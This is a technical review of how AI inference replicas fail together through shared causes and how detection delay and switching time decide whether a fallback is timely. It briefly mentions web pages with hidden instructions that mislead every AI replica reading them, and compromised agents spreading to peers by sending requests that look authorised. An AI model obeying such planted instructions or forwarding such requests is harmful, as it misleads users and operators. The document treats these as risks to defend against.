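# Correlated failures across replicas of AI inference systems and the time available for fallback

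## Shared-cause failures and the time left to fall back

An AI inference service runs a trained model to answer requests, such as a chat message, a piece of code to complete or a camera image to classify. One running copy of a large model can handle only a limited number of requests at a time, so operators run many copies. Each copy, together with the software that serves it, is a replica. A fleet is all the replicas, cars or software agents that run the same model or software under one operator.

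Replicas add capacity and some protection, because healthy ones can take over the work of one that breaks down, a process called failover. Failover stops helping in a common-cause failure, when one cause, such as a faulty update, breaks many replicas at once or close together. The operator then needs a fallback, or conservative mode, which is a simpler, slower or more restricted way of operating that is safer while the main system can't be trusted. Whether the fallback starts in time depends on how fast someone notices the fault, how long the switch takes, and how long the fault can run before it does harm.

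### How a model is served

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes one large installation at Microsoft, where all three authors work. A gateway passes each request to a load balancer, which chooses where to send it. The load balancer probes the replicas to see which respond, favours those whose GPUs (the processors that run the model) have room, groups requests into batches and caps the amount of text in the queue. The inference engine has already loaded the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. It runs the request through them and generates the answer piece by piece. A separate control plane holds the settings for traffic, load balancing and engines.

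Replicas of a model load the same weights and usually run the same engine version with the same configuration, on the same kind of accelerator and over the same network. If the service looks up information before answering, the replicas also read the same search index or customer database. This uniformity makes the replicas cheap to run and their answers consistent, but it also means that a fault in any of these parts can affect every replica.

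### What independence is worth

For example, a service might run three replicas, each of which can carry the whole load alone and is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or one millionth, which is about half a minute a year. If they always fail together, all three are down 1% of the time, more than three and a half days a year, and the second and third replicas add no availability.

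Brooker (2023), in *Exponential Value at Linear Cost*, gives the general form. With *N* hosts, each available a fraction *A* of the time, the availability of the whole is

1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*

and if all of them sit in one data centre with availability *D*, it drops to

*D* × (1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*).

With *A* at 99% and *D* at 99.9%, three hosts and three hundred hosts both give about 99.9% availability, because the data centre alone causes roughly a thousand times the downtime that three independent hosts would. *D* could also stand for an engine version or a configuration file that every replica loads. Real fleets mostly fall between full independence and total dependence. Engineers often model this with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose causes also make its redundant partners fail.

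The relevant count is therefore the number of failure domains, meaning sets of replicas that one fault can take down together. *Availability with redundancy*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a service that needs ten servers at peak. Adding ten more in a second zone, with its own power and network, amounts to one spare rather than ten, because a whole zone can fail at once. Five servers in each of three zones protect against the loss of any one zone just as well, with fifteen machines instead of twenty. For AI replicas, however, zones separate only some of the causes of failure. Three zones with separate power are still a single failure domain for a software bug if they all run the same release, because the bug can take down all three.

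Retries also help less when failures share a cause. Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues (2026) describe *DICOMPUTE*, a framework for spreading inference over many owners' machines. They give the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds as 1 − *p*^*k*, where *p* is the failure rate of one attempt, but warn that attempts are rarely independent. If one attempt in ten fails at random, at least one of three attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time, but if the request itself triggers the bug, all three fail.

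### Four kinds of shared cause

Infrastructure is the most familiar shared cause. AWS's *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* lists power, cooling, the network and DNS (which translates names into network addresses). *DICOMPUTE* adds shared control planes and identity providers. On a smaller scale, *LUMEN* (2026), a study of recovery in language-model serving, notes that when one host machine crashes, every GPU and serving process on it goes down too. The replacement then has to reload the whole model, which takes the largest share of the recovery time.

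Software and configuration form a second group of causes. AWS observes that every server in a typical fleet runs the same program with the same limits. A good load balancer also gives them all about the same load, so when one server runs out of a resource, the rest are close to running out as well. Operators can also cause correlated failures directly by running a command on all machines at once. The usual defence is a staged rollout, in which the operator releases a change to a small part of the fleet first and waits before extending it.

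Replicas can also fail together because the model itself is wrong, even when the serving system works perfectly. Those with the same weights may word their answers differently, because generation usually involves some random choice, but they share whatever misconception produced the answer. Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for using a group of language models as validators, notes that validators with different prompts or roles may still share the biases of their model family. It cites an older result by Knight and Leveson, who found that independently written versions of a program still failed together. The proposed method therefore selects validators based on the measured correlation between their errors, rather than simply counting votes.

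The last group is shared inputs and tools. A stale price feed or a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents misleads every replica that reads it. Sometimes the shared input is only an error message. In *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), 100 agents were running in parallel when the model provider returned a momentary error. All 100 retried at the same fixed interval and hit the provider's rate limit together each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. Adding a small random delay to each retry spreads the requests out. This case is close to a cascading failure, in which one component's breakdown raises the load on the next until that fails too.

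Sorting failures by cause helps in choosing a backup, because the backup has to differ from the main system in the part that failed. For example, a second data centre doesn't help if it runs the same bad release, and neither does a different release that reads from the same poisoned database.

### Outages and silent failures

In an outage, the replicas stop answering or return errors, so health probes fail, error counts jump, and the alarm usually goes off quickly. In a silent failure, the replicas keep returning answers in the usual format, but the answers are wrong or lower in quality than usual.

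Pandey and Singh also encountered one of these failures. Two processes serving the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the second write erased the turn the first had added. Every request still returned a success code, and latency and error rates did not change. Pandey and Singh found the bug only because they happened to be running a benchmark of consistency over long conversations, and its scores fell. Their catalogue of five cases shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

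The problem is older than language models. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a paper about Microsoft's cloud, defines a gray failure as a situation in which at least one application detects that the system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports it as healthy. In one case, virtual machines had lost most of their network connection, but the monitor still received their "alive" signals by another route and detected no problem before a user complained. Such faults, including memory leaks, often start small, grow until users suffer, and trigger an accurate alarm only when the system finally goes down.

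Silent faults also undermine redundancy without any shared cause, because the load balancer keeps sending work to the bad replica. Huang and colleagues calculate the effect for network switches. If a job makes *m* calls, each to one of *n* components at random, it reaches a given faulty one with probability 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. An agent that makes thirty model calls per task across ten replicas, one of them corrupt, would reach the corrupt one in about 96% of its tasks.

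Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that gray failure is the normal case for AI systems, but his paper, which is about British financial regulation, offers no data for this. Ranganathan and colleagues found that automatic monitoring caught about 74% of the 156 serious incidents in their study before customers reported them. That figure can't show whether Shelby is right, because degradations that nobody noticed were never counted as incidents. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), for example, documents that evaluations can miss real degradation.

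### From onset to harm

Four moments matter in any of these failures: the onset of the fault, the alarm, the switch (when the fallback takes effect), and the first harm the fallback should prevent.

- Detection delay runs from onset to alarm.
- Switching time runs from the alarm until the fallback is in force.
- Time to harm runs from onset to the first harm.
- Lead time is what remains between alarm and harm, or time to harm minus detection delay.

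A fallback is timely if

detection delay + switching time ≤ time to harm,

which is the same as requiring that switching time not exceed lead time. Suppose a fleet of agents that pays invoices starts reading a corrupted supplier list at 9:00, and the bank sends out the payments at 9:30. An alarm at 9:20 leaves ten minutes of lead time. If the operator can block the agents' access to the bank in five minutes, no money leaves. If it takes fifteen, the fallback arrives five minutes late, however good the alarm was.

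Car makers work with the same inequality. The safety standard ISO 26262 defines a fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, and a Texas Instruments safety manual for one of its microcontrollers requires the chip to detect a fault and enter a safe state within that interval. The manual also ties the frequency of checks to the interval, because a check that runs every ten minutes can add up to ten minutes of detection delay. The minimum is also the better measure for AI services, since harm can come sooner than the average. Even in cars, the interval is hard to pin down. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) notes that engineers can record when a fault occurred but rely on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. It is even harder to judge when harm begins if a chatbot gives slightly worse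 medical advice.

Silent failures put the most strain on the inequality, because harm may begin with the first wrong answer. Shelby's example is a credit model that meets a new group of customers. It keeps scoring every application on time, and its scores are increasingly wrong. If each wrong decision counts as harm, time to harm is close to zero and no fallback can be timely. It can only limit the damage, which grows roughly as

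requests per minute × share of answers spoiled × (detection delay + switching time).

If a fault spoils 1% of 1,000 requests a minute and runs for six hours before the alarm and one hour after it, it produces 4,200 bad answers. Cutting the detection delay to ten minutes reduces that to 700. A staged rollout instead reduces the share of requests affected, but a smaller share also makes the fault harder for monitors to detect. A silent failure still leaves time to fall back when someone checks the output before anyone acts on it, or when the action waits for a nightly batch.

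### Conservative modes

Operators have a few fallback modes, which differ in how much service they preserve and in what they still share with the failed system.

| Mode | What users still get | What may fail along with the main system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or queueing requests | An error, or a late answer | The gateway; a queue also releases its backlog all at once |
| A smaller model | Weaker answers | Engine, accelerators, input data, some errors of the model family |
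| Fixed rules | Answers in cases the rules foresee | Input data |
| Read-only access for agents | Search and advice, but no payments, messages or edits | Everything on the model side, so the advice may be wrong |
| Human review | Checked answers, slowly | The data and tools that reviewers rely on |
| Full stop | Nothing | The channel that carries the stop command |

Operators can also fail over to another provider's model, which shares fewer causes of failure with the primary model than a smaller model from the same family does. But the fallback route must follow the same rules as the normal one. On privacy, Kakkad and colleagues argue that when no permitted machine is free, the system should queue the request, use an approved fallback or refuse, and never silently send the data somewhere forbidden.

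AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that fallback strategies can cause more problems than they fix, and that a bad one may take years to show its effects. A fallback path that runs once in two years gets little testing, and it runs for the first time during an emergency. Shelby has a similar worry about people. If a bank has neglected its manual process since the AI took over, it has no working fallback, so he wants firms to staff and rehearse that process. The AWS objection seems strongest for ordinary crashes, where the same effort could make the main system more reliable. That option is mostly unavailable at short notice when the model itself gives wrong answers.

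### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence on these intervals comes from five kinds of source. Mathematical models show what follows from given failure rates and correlations, but the modeller has to supply the rates. Engineers of cars, aircraft and nuclear plants have long budgeted for shared failures, though mostly in hardware whose faults are better understood than a language model's. In controlled experiments, researchers can measure detection delay because they know exactly when they planted the fault, but planted faults may not resemble real ones. Statistics of production incidents give frequencies and durations under real load, but they omit incidents nobody noticed and often minor ones too. Ranganathan and colleagues, for example, counted only two high severity levels and could not release the raw data. Reports on single incidents come closest to a full timeline, sometimes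 to the minute, but the company whose system failed usually writes them and chooses which failures to write about.

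## Models of redundancy when copies fail together

### The beta factor

The beta factor puts a fleet's position between full independence and total dependence into a single number. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, trace it to work by Fleming and note that safety standards still use it by default. Take a component that fails at a rate λ, meaning so many times a year. Some of its failures have causes that touch nothing else, and the rest have causes that fail the whole redundant group:

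λ = λ_own + λ_shared

β = λ_shared / λ

If a replica fails at a total rate λ, and a fraction β of its failures also affect the other replicas, it fails alone at rate (1 − β)λ and together with the others at rate βλ. For example, if a replica fails ten times a year and the other replicas fail with it on one of those occasions, β is 0.1.

The same split works for failures per request. Suppose three replicas answer every request, the system returns whatever answer at least two of them give, and each replica fails on 1% of requests. The vote goes wrong when two or three replicas fail on the same request. If they fail independently, that happens with probability

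3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. With a beta factor of 0.1, a shared cause fails all three replicas on 0.1% of requests, and each replica fails by itself on another 0.9%. Two of these separate failures coincide on about 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.024% of requests. The vote then fails on about 0.12% of requests, four times as often as with independent replicas, even though nine in ten failures of each replica are still its own.

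If *p* is the failure probability of one replica, the vote fails with a probability of roughly

β*p* + 3 × ((1 − β)*p*)².

Adding replicas shrinks only the second term. With five replicas and a majority of three, that term drops from 0.024% to 0.0007%, but the system still fails on slightly more than 0.1% of requests. No number of replicas can bring the failure rate below 0.1%, so redundancy can improve on a single replica by a factor of at most 1/β, which is ten here.

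That limit remains even if each replica becomes more reliable. If *p* falls from 1% to 0.1%, independent failures coincide a hundred times less often, but shared failures become only ten times rarer, so nearly all the remaining failures are shared.

### Shocks that hit some replicas and spare others

In the beta-factor model, a cause disables either one replica or all of them, but many real causes disable several and leave the rest running. Marshall and Olkin's common-shock model includes these cases by giving every possible subset of components its own stream of random shocks, each of which disables every component in the subset. A component's failure rate is the sum of the shock rates of all the subsets it belongs to, and the rate at which two components fail together is the sum for the subsets that contain both. The model needs a rate for every subset, so ten replicas require 1,023 rates.

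Failure domains make the model usable because only subsets of replicas that a real fault can hit need a rate above zero. For example, suppose a service runs eight replicas on one release, four in each of two zones. Each replica fails on its own six times a year, each zone fails once a year, and a bad release hits all eight replicas three times a year. Every replica then fails ten times a year. Two replicas in the same zone share four of those ten failures, so their beta factor is 40%. For two replicas in different zones it is still 30%, because a bad release hits both zones. If half the replicas in each zone ran a different release with separate faults, two replicas that differed in both zone and release would have a beta factor of zero, but a single beta factor for the whole fleet would not show these differences between pairs.

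Two simpler models treat the replicas as interchangeable. In the binomial failure rate model, shocks arrive at some rate, and each working replica independently fails with the same probability when a shock occurs. In the lethal-shock model, every shock fails all the replicas, which is the beta-factor model applied to the whole fleet. Both models also allow replicas to fail individually. A burst of unusually long prompts that exhausts the memory of some machines looks like a binomial shock, and a broken configuration file that reaches every machine at once looks like a lethal one.

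Lagos and Ávila place both models in a wider family, in which a common stress level rises over time, sometimes in jumps, and each component fails once the stress exceeds its own random tolerance. They give six models from this family the same pairwise beta factor, so that the dependence between any two components is equally strong in all six, and then compare how many of 30 components fail, on average, at the first failure.

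| Pairwise beta factor | Lethal shock | Binomial failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| 20% | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.94 | 15.0 |

The low averages for the lethal shock are misleading. At a beta factor of 50%, thirty out of thirty-one first failures involve a single component, and the other disables all thirty components. In the binomial version, which Lagos and Ávila set up without any separate failures, each shock disables about half the fleet.

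Which model predicts more outages depends on how much spare capacity the fleet has. In the 50% row, if the service can run on ten of its thirty replicas, single shocks cause outages about twelve times as often in the lethal model, because a shock in the binomial model rarely fails twenty-one or more replicas. If the service needs twenty replicas, single shocks cause outages nearly four times as often in the binomial model, because shocks come four times as often and almost every one fails at least eleven replicas. An operator who only knows how often two replicas fail together can't tell which model applies.

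The two kinds of shock also leave different amounts of time for fallback. After a binomial shock, the surviving replicas can carry some of the work while the operator reacts. A lethal shock takes out every replica at once, so the operator gets no warning from a partial loss and has no replica left to fail over to.

### Shared difficulty

Random shocks in time suit crashes better than wrong answers, which depend on the question. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a one-factor Gaussian copula instead, a tool that credit-risk modellers also use. A copula joins separate error rates into one joint distribution without changing any of them. For each question, every language model gets a hidden score

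*Z* = √ρ × *U* + √(1 − ρ) × *ξ*,

where *U* and *ξ* are both standard normal random numbers. All models share the same *U* on a given question, while each draws its own *ξ*. A model answers wrongly when its score falls below a threshold, which is set to reproduce that model's own error rate. The correlation ρ runs from 0, where errors are independent, to 1, where models with equal error rates always err together. Turkmen and colleagues read *U* as the difficulty of the question.

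They prove that correlated errors leave a floor here too. If every model has error rate ε and every pair has the same correlation, then even the best possible way of combining infinitely many models errs with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Models that err on 20% of questions with a correlation of 0.5 can get down to about 11.7% and no further.

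The same formula applies to the voting example in the table, where each replica fails on 1% of requests and a majority decides.

| Dependence between replicas | Three replicas | Five replicas | Unlimited replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Copula with ρ = 0.5 | 0.31% | 0.19% | 0.05% |

Two given replicas fail together about equally often in the last two rows, on 0.11% and 0.13% of requests. But under the copula, a vote of three fails more than twice as often, while the failure rate eventually levels off half as high as replicas are added. A fairly hard question often makes two of three replicas fail, which is enough to lose the vote, but a larger group can still outvote the errors. Using the beta-factor model for convenience may therefore underestimate the failure rate of small groups and overestimate that of large ones.

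Turkmen and colleagues tested the copula on twelve language models and 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. For each pair of models, they chose the correlation that reproduced how often both erred, then simulated errors and counted how many models were wrong at once. The simulated counts closely matched the real ones. This is decent evidence for the shape of the dependence, because the fitting guarantees a match only for pairs.

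Their evidence for the floor is weaker. The combined error stopped falling as they added models, and it rose with all twelve. But their combining rule had to learn 4,096 possible patterns of answers from about 6,700 questions, so a shortage of data caused at least part of the problem.

### Comparing replicas

Operators can also use a second replica as a detector. Both replicas process the same request, and a mismatch raises the alarm. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components*, work out when this fails, for hardware faults such as radiation that flips bits in the memory of an accelerator in orbit. The comparison misses an error only when both replicas are wrong in exactly the same way. To allow for shared faults, they suppose that with probability θ both replicas suffer the same fault pattern, and that otherwise the two patterns are independent.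 The probability of a missed error is then

θ*q* + (1 − θ)*c*,

where *q* is the chance that one replica's result is corrupt and *c* is the chance that two independent replicas are corrupt in the same way.

Suppose *q* is 1% and there are a thousand equally likely wrong results. Two independent replicas then agree on a wrong result once in ten million requests. If θ is 0.1, the replicas agree on a wrong result once in a thousand requests, ten thousand times as often. The alarm rate drops from 2.0% of requests to 1.8%, so an operator who watches only how often the replicas disagree would see a slight improvement.

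Adding replicas and requiring them all to agree makes *c* smaller still, but a fault that hits all of them produces unanimous wrong answers. The number of possible answers also affects *c*. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two independent errors always match, and *c* rises to 0.01% in this example.

When an error is caught, the fallback has to supply an answer. If the fallback is safe, only missed errors do harm. For this case, Liu and colleagues derive a rule of thumb that the chance of a missed error per task should stay below the tolerated chance of any missed error divided by the number of tasks. A service that handles a million requests a day and accepts a 1% daily chance of a missed error needs a miss rate below one in a hundred million. The miss rate of the independent pair above is ten times too high, and that of the pair with shared faults is 100,000 times too high.

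Liu and colleagues recommend putting the replicas in separate fault domains, such as different memory banks or processors, to lower θ. That should work for flipped bits, but it won't help with a misconception in the weights, for which θ is close to 1 on any hardware. Their formulas also require a reliable comparator. Bit patterns are easy to compare, but two correct answers from a language model may differ in every sentence, and another language model used to judge whether they mean the same thing may have the same misconception.

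A checksum avoids part of the problem because it compares data with an earlier record of itself instead of with another replica. Liu and colleagues show that a suitable check of *h* protected bits misses random corruption with probability at most 2^−*h*, which is less than one in four billion for 32 bits. A check computed while the weights were intact will detect a corrupted file even when every replica has loaded it, but it can't detect errors that were already in the weights when training ended.

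### The risk floor of a fleet

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, carry the argument from votes to harm. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though they write in their own names and call the paper preliminary. They consider a fleet of AI agents, each of which can cause harm through its actions, and write the harm from one agent as

harm = *a* × *M* × *B* + own harm.

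*B* is 1 when a shared shock strikes and 0 otherwise, *M* is the size of the shock, and *a* is how strongly the agent depends on whatever the fleet shares. The agents' own harms are independent of one another and have the same average. These harms average out as the fleet grows, but the shock doesn't, because it hits every agent at the same moment.

To measure the risk, they use expected shortfall, the average harm per agent in the worst few percent of episodes. If the average *a* is 1 and the shock strikes with probability *p*, no more often than the worst share of episodes *s*, then the expected shortfall of a very large fleet approaches

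*M* × *p* / *s* + average own harm.

In the worked example, a shock of size 1 strikes 3% of the time, each agent's own harm averages 0.15, and *s* is 5%. The floor on expected shortfall is 0.03/0.05 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an average harm of 0.18 over all episodes. In a simulation with up to 2,048 agents, expected shortfall settled at 0.752. Without the shock, it would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

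The floor follows almost directly from the assumption that one shock strikes the whole fleet. It doesn't show whether or how often real models suffer such shocks, and Nagaraj and Lee say their numbers are only illustrative. The formula is more useful for estimating the benefit of diversification. If half of the agents moved to a second model with independent shocks of the same size and frequency, the expected shortfall would fall only from 0.75 to about 0.66, because each shock would do half the damage but there would be twice as many of them.

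Nagaraj and Lee also argue that detection can't lower the floor for irreversible actions. In this version of the model, only taking the dangerous ability away from the agents or exposing fewer of them to the shared shock can lower it. This result again depends on the assumption that detection acts only after the irreversible action is complete, so harm always comes before the alarm. The assumption doesn't hold for a payment that waits half an hour at the bank, so detection becomes somewhat useful again if an operator adds such a delay.

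They consider fleets in which every agent runs a different model and adds to its own harm a fraction *r* of its peers' average harm, for instance because it escalates when they do. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is constant, the effect only enlarges existing shared risk. With *r* at 0.6, the floor in the example rises from 0.75 to 1.875, but a large fleet without a shared shock still has no bad tail, because the agents' separate harms average out before they are multiplied.

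The result changes if agents rely on one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee raise *r* from 0.1 to 0.6 in the 3% of episodes that are stressful, and they remove the shared model entirely. Average harm is then 0.167 in calm episodes and 0.375 in stressful ones, and the expected shortfall is 0.292 against an overall average of 0.173. Model diversity cannot remove that gap. Splitting the fleet into groups that interact only internally and face independent stress gradually removes it, but a gap of 0.023 remains with sixteen groups.

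It seems debatable how new this source of shared risk is. The agents share no model, but they are all under the same stress at the same time. That stress is a common cause, and it acts through how the agents behave towards each other. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in *r* under stress an untested conjecture. They cite a herding experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models mostly followed their own information and copied the crowd less than human professionals had. This suggests that *r* is low in ordinary conditions, but does not show whether it rises under stress.

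Failures can also spread between different models. In the same paper, a compromised agent infects others through technical links and through persuasion, by sending a peer a request that looks authorised. The outbreak can spread through a large part of the fleet once each compromised agent infects more than one other on average. If each infects an average of 0.8 others through technical links and another 0.4 through persuasion, an outbreak that takes off reaches 31% of the fleet, whereas it would have stayed contained if it could spread only through technical links. Dividing the network into separate segments gives only partial protection if agents can still message each other across them. An operator who defines failure domains from the network diagram alone may therefore make them too small.

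### Where the models are weak

The most obvious problem with these models is their parameters. Lagos and Ávila chose their beta factors as scenarios, and only Turkmen and colleagues fitted theirs to AI systems, using questions with two possible answers. An AI operator has to estimate the rate of shared failures from very few events. If such failures happen twice a year on average, about one year in seven has none, and an operator who has just had such a year might conclude that β is zero.

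Even plentiful data may not reveal why agents fail together. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a hidden shared factor, contagion between agents and mutual imitation can look the same in fleet-wide totals, because all three make agents fail together more often than chance would predict. The remedies differ, however. They suggest deliberately varying which agents can talk to each other and checking whether the joint failures change.

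A second weakness is exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the labels of any two components doesn't change the joint probabilities. Lagos and Ávila rely on it throughout, and so does the floor formula of Turkmen and colleagues, which uses a single correlation for all pairs. Real fleets violate it whenever some replicas share a rack or a release and others don't. Turkmen and colleagues found higher correlations within model families than across them, so they fitted a separate correlation to each pair. The general Marshall–Olkin model also avoids the assumption, as in the example with two zones, but it requires finding all the extra rates.

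The shock models in Lagos and Ávila's experiments also leave out cascades. In these models, a replica fails at the same rate however many others have already failed. In real systems, the surviving replicas take on more load, which raises their failure rate.

Failures that depend on the input are harder to account for in these models. Even if each replica fails on 1% of requests, the benefit of voting depends on how those failures are distributed. If every request carries an independent 1% risk for each replica, a majority vote of three fails on 0.03% of requests. If every replica always fails on the same 1% of requests, voting doesn't help. In an intermediate case, each replica has a 0.1% chance of failing on the 90% of requests that are easy and a 9.1% chance on the 10% that are hard. The average failure rate is still 1%, and the replicas' errors on any given request are independent, but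 a vote of three fails on 0.23% of requests because the failures cluster on the hard ones.

In this last case, adding replicas would eventually drive the failure rate to zero, since each replica is usually right even on hard requests. In general, as the number of voting replicas grows very large, the failure rate levels off at the share of requests on which each replica is more likely to be wrong than right. The copula formula computes this share from a bell curve of difficulty, and the beta-factor model sets it to β*p*.

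That share depends on the users as much as on the fleet. If new customers send more of the requests that make the model fail, the floor rises even though every component works as before, and a beta factor estimated from last month's traffic is out of date. The share also stops being a matter of chance once someone deliberately looks for such requests, because an attacker who finds one can send it to every replica as often as they like.

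## Models of failure timing and detection delay

Whether a fallback starts in time depends on how far apart failures are as well as how often they happen. When replicas fail one at a time, the operator learns from the first failure that the spare capacity is gone, but the operator often gets no such warning when the failures share a cause.

### How much warning a failure gives

Suppose a service runs three replicas and needs two of them. Each replica fails once per 1,000 hours on average, the beta factor is 0.1, and a repair takes one hour. The service can go down in two ways.

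- Two replicas fail in succession. A first separate failure occurs 3 × 0.0009 times an hour, and one of the other two replicas fails during the repair with probability 2 × 0.0009. Multiplied together, that is about 5 losses of service per million hours.
- A shared shock takes out all three replicas. This happens 0.1 × 0.001 times an hour, or 100 times per million hours.

About 95% of losses occur without any earlier single failure. In the other 5%, the second failure can occur at any point during the one-hour repair, which leaves half an hour of lead time on average, plenty for most fallbacks.

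Single failures are also a poor alarm. They occur about once a fortnight, and only one in 560 precedes a loss.

Faster repair raises the share of losses that come without warning. If a repair takes six minutes, successive failures cause 0.5 losses per million hours, and shared shocks cause 99.5% of the total. If it takes ten hours, shared shocks cause about two thirds. Cutting repair time from one hour to six minutes is still worthwhile, but it removes only about 4% of all losses.

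Milder shocks don't help here. If every failure comes from binomial shocks, each of which fails any given replica with probability 0.1, the pairwise beta factor is the same. But these shocks fail at least two of the three replicas at once 280 times per million hours, because any pair can fail together.

### Time to failure in a partly failed system

Engineers usually quote a system's mean time to failure for the state in which everything works. The decision to repair or fall back comes later, when something has already broken. Lagos and Ávila therefore compute the mean time to failure for every combination of working and failed components. For each combination,

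time to failure = average wait for the next failure event + average time to failure in the state that follows,

and the value is zero once the system is down. Their algorithm starts from the states with the fewest working components and works back to the complete system.

If nobody repairs the three-replica service, any failure after it is down to two replicas ends it. With two replicas, failures occur at a rate of 2 × 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.0019 an hour, so the service's mean time to failure is 526 hours. With all three working, the mean time to the next failure is 357 hours, and 27 in 28 of these failures leave two replicas running. The service's mean time to failure is then 357 + (27/28) × 526, or about 865 hours. Losing one replica therefore cuts its expected remaining life to 61% of the original value.

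Counting failures is enough when replicas are interchangeable, but in other systems it also matters which components have failed. The smallest example in the paper has three components and works if the third works or if the first two both do. A comparable AI service might have a large model that can answer alone and a backup that needs both a small model and a search index. If the three parts fail independently at equal rates, losing either part of the backup leaves the service with 86% of its original expected life, while losing the large model leaves it with 43%.

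The repair rule based on these values is to repair everything that has failed once the system's expected remaining life drops below a chosen fraction of a new system's. In the small example, an outage costs thirty times as much as replacing a component. Measured as a multiple of the cost of one outage, repairing at the first failure costs 0.10 per average component lifetime. Waiting until the large model fails or the service goes down costs 0.73, and waiting for an outage costs 0.92.

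Lagos and Ávila tested the rule on 22 benchmark networks of up to 30 components, with 31 failure models and 45 combinations of costs. One model had independent failures, and the other thirty came from six families of shared shocks at five beta factors each. On the 19 networks small enough for them to compute the best possible policy, the best threshold cost a median of 0.36% more than that policy. Across all 22, it never cost more than the best rule based on a count of failed components, and it saved a median of 4.2% compared with that rule.

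The extra cost over the best possible policy fell from a median of 1.4% with independent failures to 0.04% at a beta factor of 50%. Lagos and Ávila explain that when failures come in large batches, the next batch is likely to bring the system down whatever its current state. Detailed knowledge of which replicas have failed is therefore least useful in fleets where shared causes account for the largest proportion of failures.

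The counting rule has the advantage of exact formulas. Lagos, Navarro and Olivero (2026) derive them in *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* for an operator who repairs after a fixed number of failures. One formula gives the probability that the system goes down before the repair. In the three-replica service, even an operator who repairs at the first failure finds the whole service down in one case out of 28.

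Both papers treat repair as instantaneous, so they leave out switching time. They also assume the operator always knows which components have failed, but in a silent failure the operator has to infer that from the answers.

### Detecting a rise in the error rate

The standard tool for this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. Suppose someone checks requests one by one and marks each as a success or a failure. The healthy failure rate is *q*₀, and the operator wants to know when it has risen to *q*₁. CUSUM keeps a running score:

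1. Start at zero.
2. After a failure, add ln(*q*₁/*q*₀).
3. After a success, add ln((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)), which is a negative number.
4. If the score is below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

To detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 20%, each failure adds 2.30 to the score and each success subtracts 0.20. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, keeps false alarms to at most one per 10,000 requests on average. Four failures in a row trigger the alarm, and so do five failures with up to eleven successes in between. While the service is healthy, the score loses about 0.15 per request on average and is usually near zero. After the fault, it gains about 0.30 per request on average.

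That average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the faulty and the healthy failure rates, a measure of how much evidence one request supplies:

*D* = *q*₁ ln(*q*₁/*q*₀) + (1 − *q*₁) ln((1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)).

Dividing the threshold by the gain gives the approximation

detection delay in requests ≈ ln(mean run between false alarms) / *D*.

As false alarms become very rare, no detector can achieve a shorter worst-case delay than this. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) states this result formally and credits Moustakides with the proof that CUSUM attains this delay.

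With one false alarm per 10,000 requests, the formula gives these delays:

| Failure rate rises from 2% to | Checked requests until the alarm | Extra failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31 | 6 |
| 8% | 174 | 10 |
| 3% | about 4,200 | 42 |

Smaller faults cause more failures before the alarm, because the detection delay grows faster than the failure rate shrinks. Reducing false alarms adds little delay, since the delay grows only logarithmically as they become rarer. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 8 requests to the delay for the largest fault and 44 for the middle one.

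In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) provide a check on the approximation. They study AI systems that store the answer to a multi-step problem and reuse it. When the underlying facts change, the stored answer becomes stale, and every replica that reads it gives the same wrong reply. For a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25%, they calculated an exact worst-case detection delay of 41 uses with a mean of about 160,000 uses between false alarms, and 54 uses with a mean of about 3 million. The approximation gives 53 and 66, so it somewhat overestimates the delay in this range.

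The main finding is that, for this fault, the score should count a failure about seven times as much as a success. Many memory systems weight them equally, so one success cancels one failure. With equal weights, the score falls on average whenever the memory fails less than half the time, so an alarm requires a chance run of failures. The equal-weight rule took 5.7 and 13 times as long to raise an alarm at the two false-alarm rates.

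The floor at zero also matters because, without it, a memory that has worked well for months builds up credit that failures must use up before the counter can retire it. Zhou and colleagues show that two common counters without a floor have at least a 50% and an 89% chance, respectively, of never retiring the stale memory.

In the experiments, language models answered questions about a knowledge base while the researchers edited its facts. Counters modelled on two published memory systems left about half of the stale memories in use at the end, compared with 2% for CUSUM with the right weights. In one case, an edit cut a memory's accuracy from 100% to 37%. CUSUM raised the alarm on the fourth checked answer after the edit, and the memory gave 29 stale answers in total, compared with 2,427 under the counters. The counters were idealised, with one vote per checked answer, so the published systems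 may behave differently.

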